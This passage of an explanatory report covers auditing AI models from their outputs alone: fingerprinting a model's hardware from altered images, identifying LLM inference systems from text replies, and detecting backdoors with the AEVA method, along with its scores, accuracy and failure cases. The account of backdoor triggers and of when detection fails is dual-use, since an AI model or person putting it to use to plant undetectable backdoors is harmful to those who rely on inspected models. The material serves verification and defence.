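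The result may also identify software choices instead of the processor. Before running a network, a program plans how to arrange its calculations. Schlögl and colleagues got identical outputs when they prepared a plan on one of their computers and ran it on the others, but different outputs when they ran plans from different computers on the same one. If a manufacturer prepares the plan in its office and installs it on every device, this test might identify the office computer rather than the device.

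Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, then looked for pictures that single out one processor family from four. They ran the model on all the candidate processors while altering each picture, until its label on one family differed from its label on the rest. They started from 400 pictures for each task and succeeded with 70.5% of the clothing pictures and 28.25% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The model labelled one altered picture of a shirt "coat" on Intel's Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors and "shirt" on all the others.

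The researchers couldn't choose in advance which hardware family a picture would single out, but even for the rarest family, 85 attempts on CIFAR-10 would give a 99% chance of finding a suitable picture. Once an investigator has a picture for each family, they can use a handful of queries to check whether a customer is running a model on the hardware that the licence allows.

The best of these pictures looked almost exactly like the originals, typically differing by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Saving them in an ordinary 8-bit file would probably undo the change. The experiments also covered only general-purpose processors. On a chip that uses only whole numbers, the order of a sum makes no difference unless the chip rounds or overflows along the way, so there may be nothing for the method to measure.

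### Identifying hardware from text

Language-model services can reveal their hardware in a similar way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each one. At temperature zero, each choice is an argmax: the model always takes the most probable token.

Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, identified the components of such services from their written replies alone. They ran three open models on 30 combinations of hardware and software, including three Nvidia chips and four inference engines (the programs that manage requests). Some prompts were yes-or-no questions, so the useful part of the reply was in effect a hard label. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "no" a probability of 62%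 on one combination and 44% on another, so its answer changed.

At temperature zero, researchers always identified the chip, the engine and the software for a key calculation called attention. As few as 113 prompts were enough. For one of the three models, nearly all the useful prompts were yes-or-no questions.

These perfect scores come from systems that the researchers had already measured under the same conditions. When the service handled a different number of requests at once, accuracy in identifying the chip fell to between 68% and 97%, depending on the model. When replies were randomly sampled at a temperature of 0.9, the researchers identified the chip 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, even though they repeated each prompt 50 times.

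The tester must know the model and its standing instructions, and have similar systems to measure beforehand. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore say the method may not work at all on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Does the model contain a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen label whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a classifier might recognise wolves and huskies normally but give the label "cat" to any picture that has a small yellow square in one corner. Ordinary tests don't reveal this, and an inspector can't try every possible pattern.

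Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, look for a side effect of the backdoor using only labels. A model with a backdoor reacts very strongly to the few pixels where the trigger belongs. If the inspector searches for a small change that turns other pictures into "cat", much of the change tends to collect in those pixels. For a normal class, it spreads more evenly across the picture. AEVA checks each label in turn:

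1. Take 40 clean pictures from each of the other classes and blend each one with a picture of the suspected class until it reaches the decision boundary.
2. Estimate from random steps, as in HopSkipJump, which changes lead to the suspected label, while keeping the total change small.
3. Find the pixel value with the largest share of the change. This share is the picture's peak.
4. Take the highest peak for each of the other classes and add these together to get the label's score.
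5. Flag the label if its score is far above the scores of most other labels.

AEVA uses many pictures because a single picture can easily be misleading. In a test on CIFAR-10, 47% of the peaks for a backdoored label were no higher than the highest peak for normal labels. If the pictures are independent, the chance that six peaks all fall in that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

For the final comparison, AEVA subtracts the median score from each label's score and divides by 1.4826 times the median distance from that median. It flags results above 4. If five labels have scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 6.0, the median is 2.1 and the median distance is 0.1, so the last label gets a result of about 26 and the other four are below 1.

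Guo and colleagues trained 240 models with a backdoor and 240 without one for each of three sets of small images. They counted a backdoored model as correctly identified only if AEVA flagged the right label and no others.

| Pictures | Classes | Backdoored models identified | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 96.7% | 99.2% |

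The better of two methods with full access to the model was right at least 98% of the time, so having only labels reduced accuracy little in these tests. But backdoors would probably be far rarer among the products an inspector checks than they were in the tests. If 10 of 1,000 ten-class products had one, AEVA would identify about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 46 clean products. A flag would therefore be a reason to investigate further but not enough to conclude that there was sabotage.

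The method also takes many queries. Guo and colleagues used 200 random steps for each estimate, so estimating one direction for every picture and every label of a ten-class model takes 10 × 9 × 40 × 200 = 720,000 queries. For 200 classes it takes about 318 million. At $1 per thousand images, a cloud service would charge $720 for the ten-class model and $318,000 for the 200-class model. The search normally has to repeat the estimates as it improves each change. Someone with a fast chip on their desk could run the ten-class test in minutes.

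AEVA works best when the trigger is small and affects only one or two labels. On 64 × 64 pixel images from Tiny ImageNet, it was right at least 71.7% of the time for triggers smaller than 14 × 14 pixels, but it couldn't identify the backdoored label when triggers were large. It also failed when three or more of ten labels had backdoors, because their high scores no longer stood out.

Guo and colleagues argue that large triggers are easy to see or make the model unstable. When they tested a model with a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern across the whole picture, slight random noise changed its labels for 67.8% of ordinary pictures, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. An inspector could therefore detect that kind of backdoor with a much simpler test. They left the study of triggers that change a picture's overall style to later work.

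A backdoor can also lie partly or wholly in the chip's circuits, as Warnecke, Speith and colleagues showed in *Evil from Within* (2023). An inspector who tests only a copy of the model can therefore miss such a backdoor.
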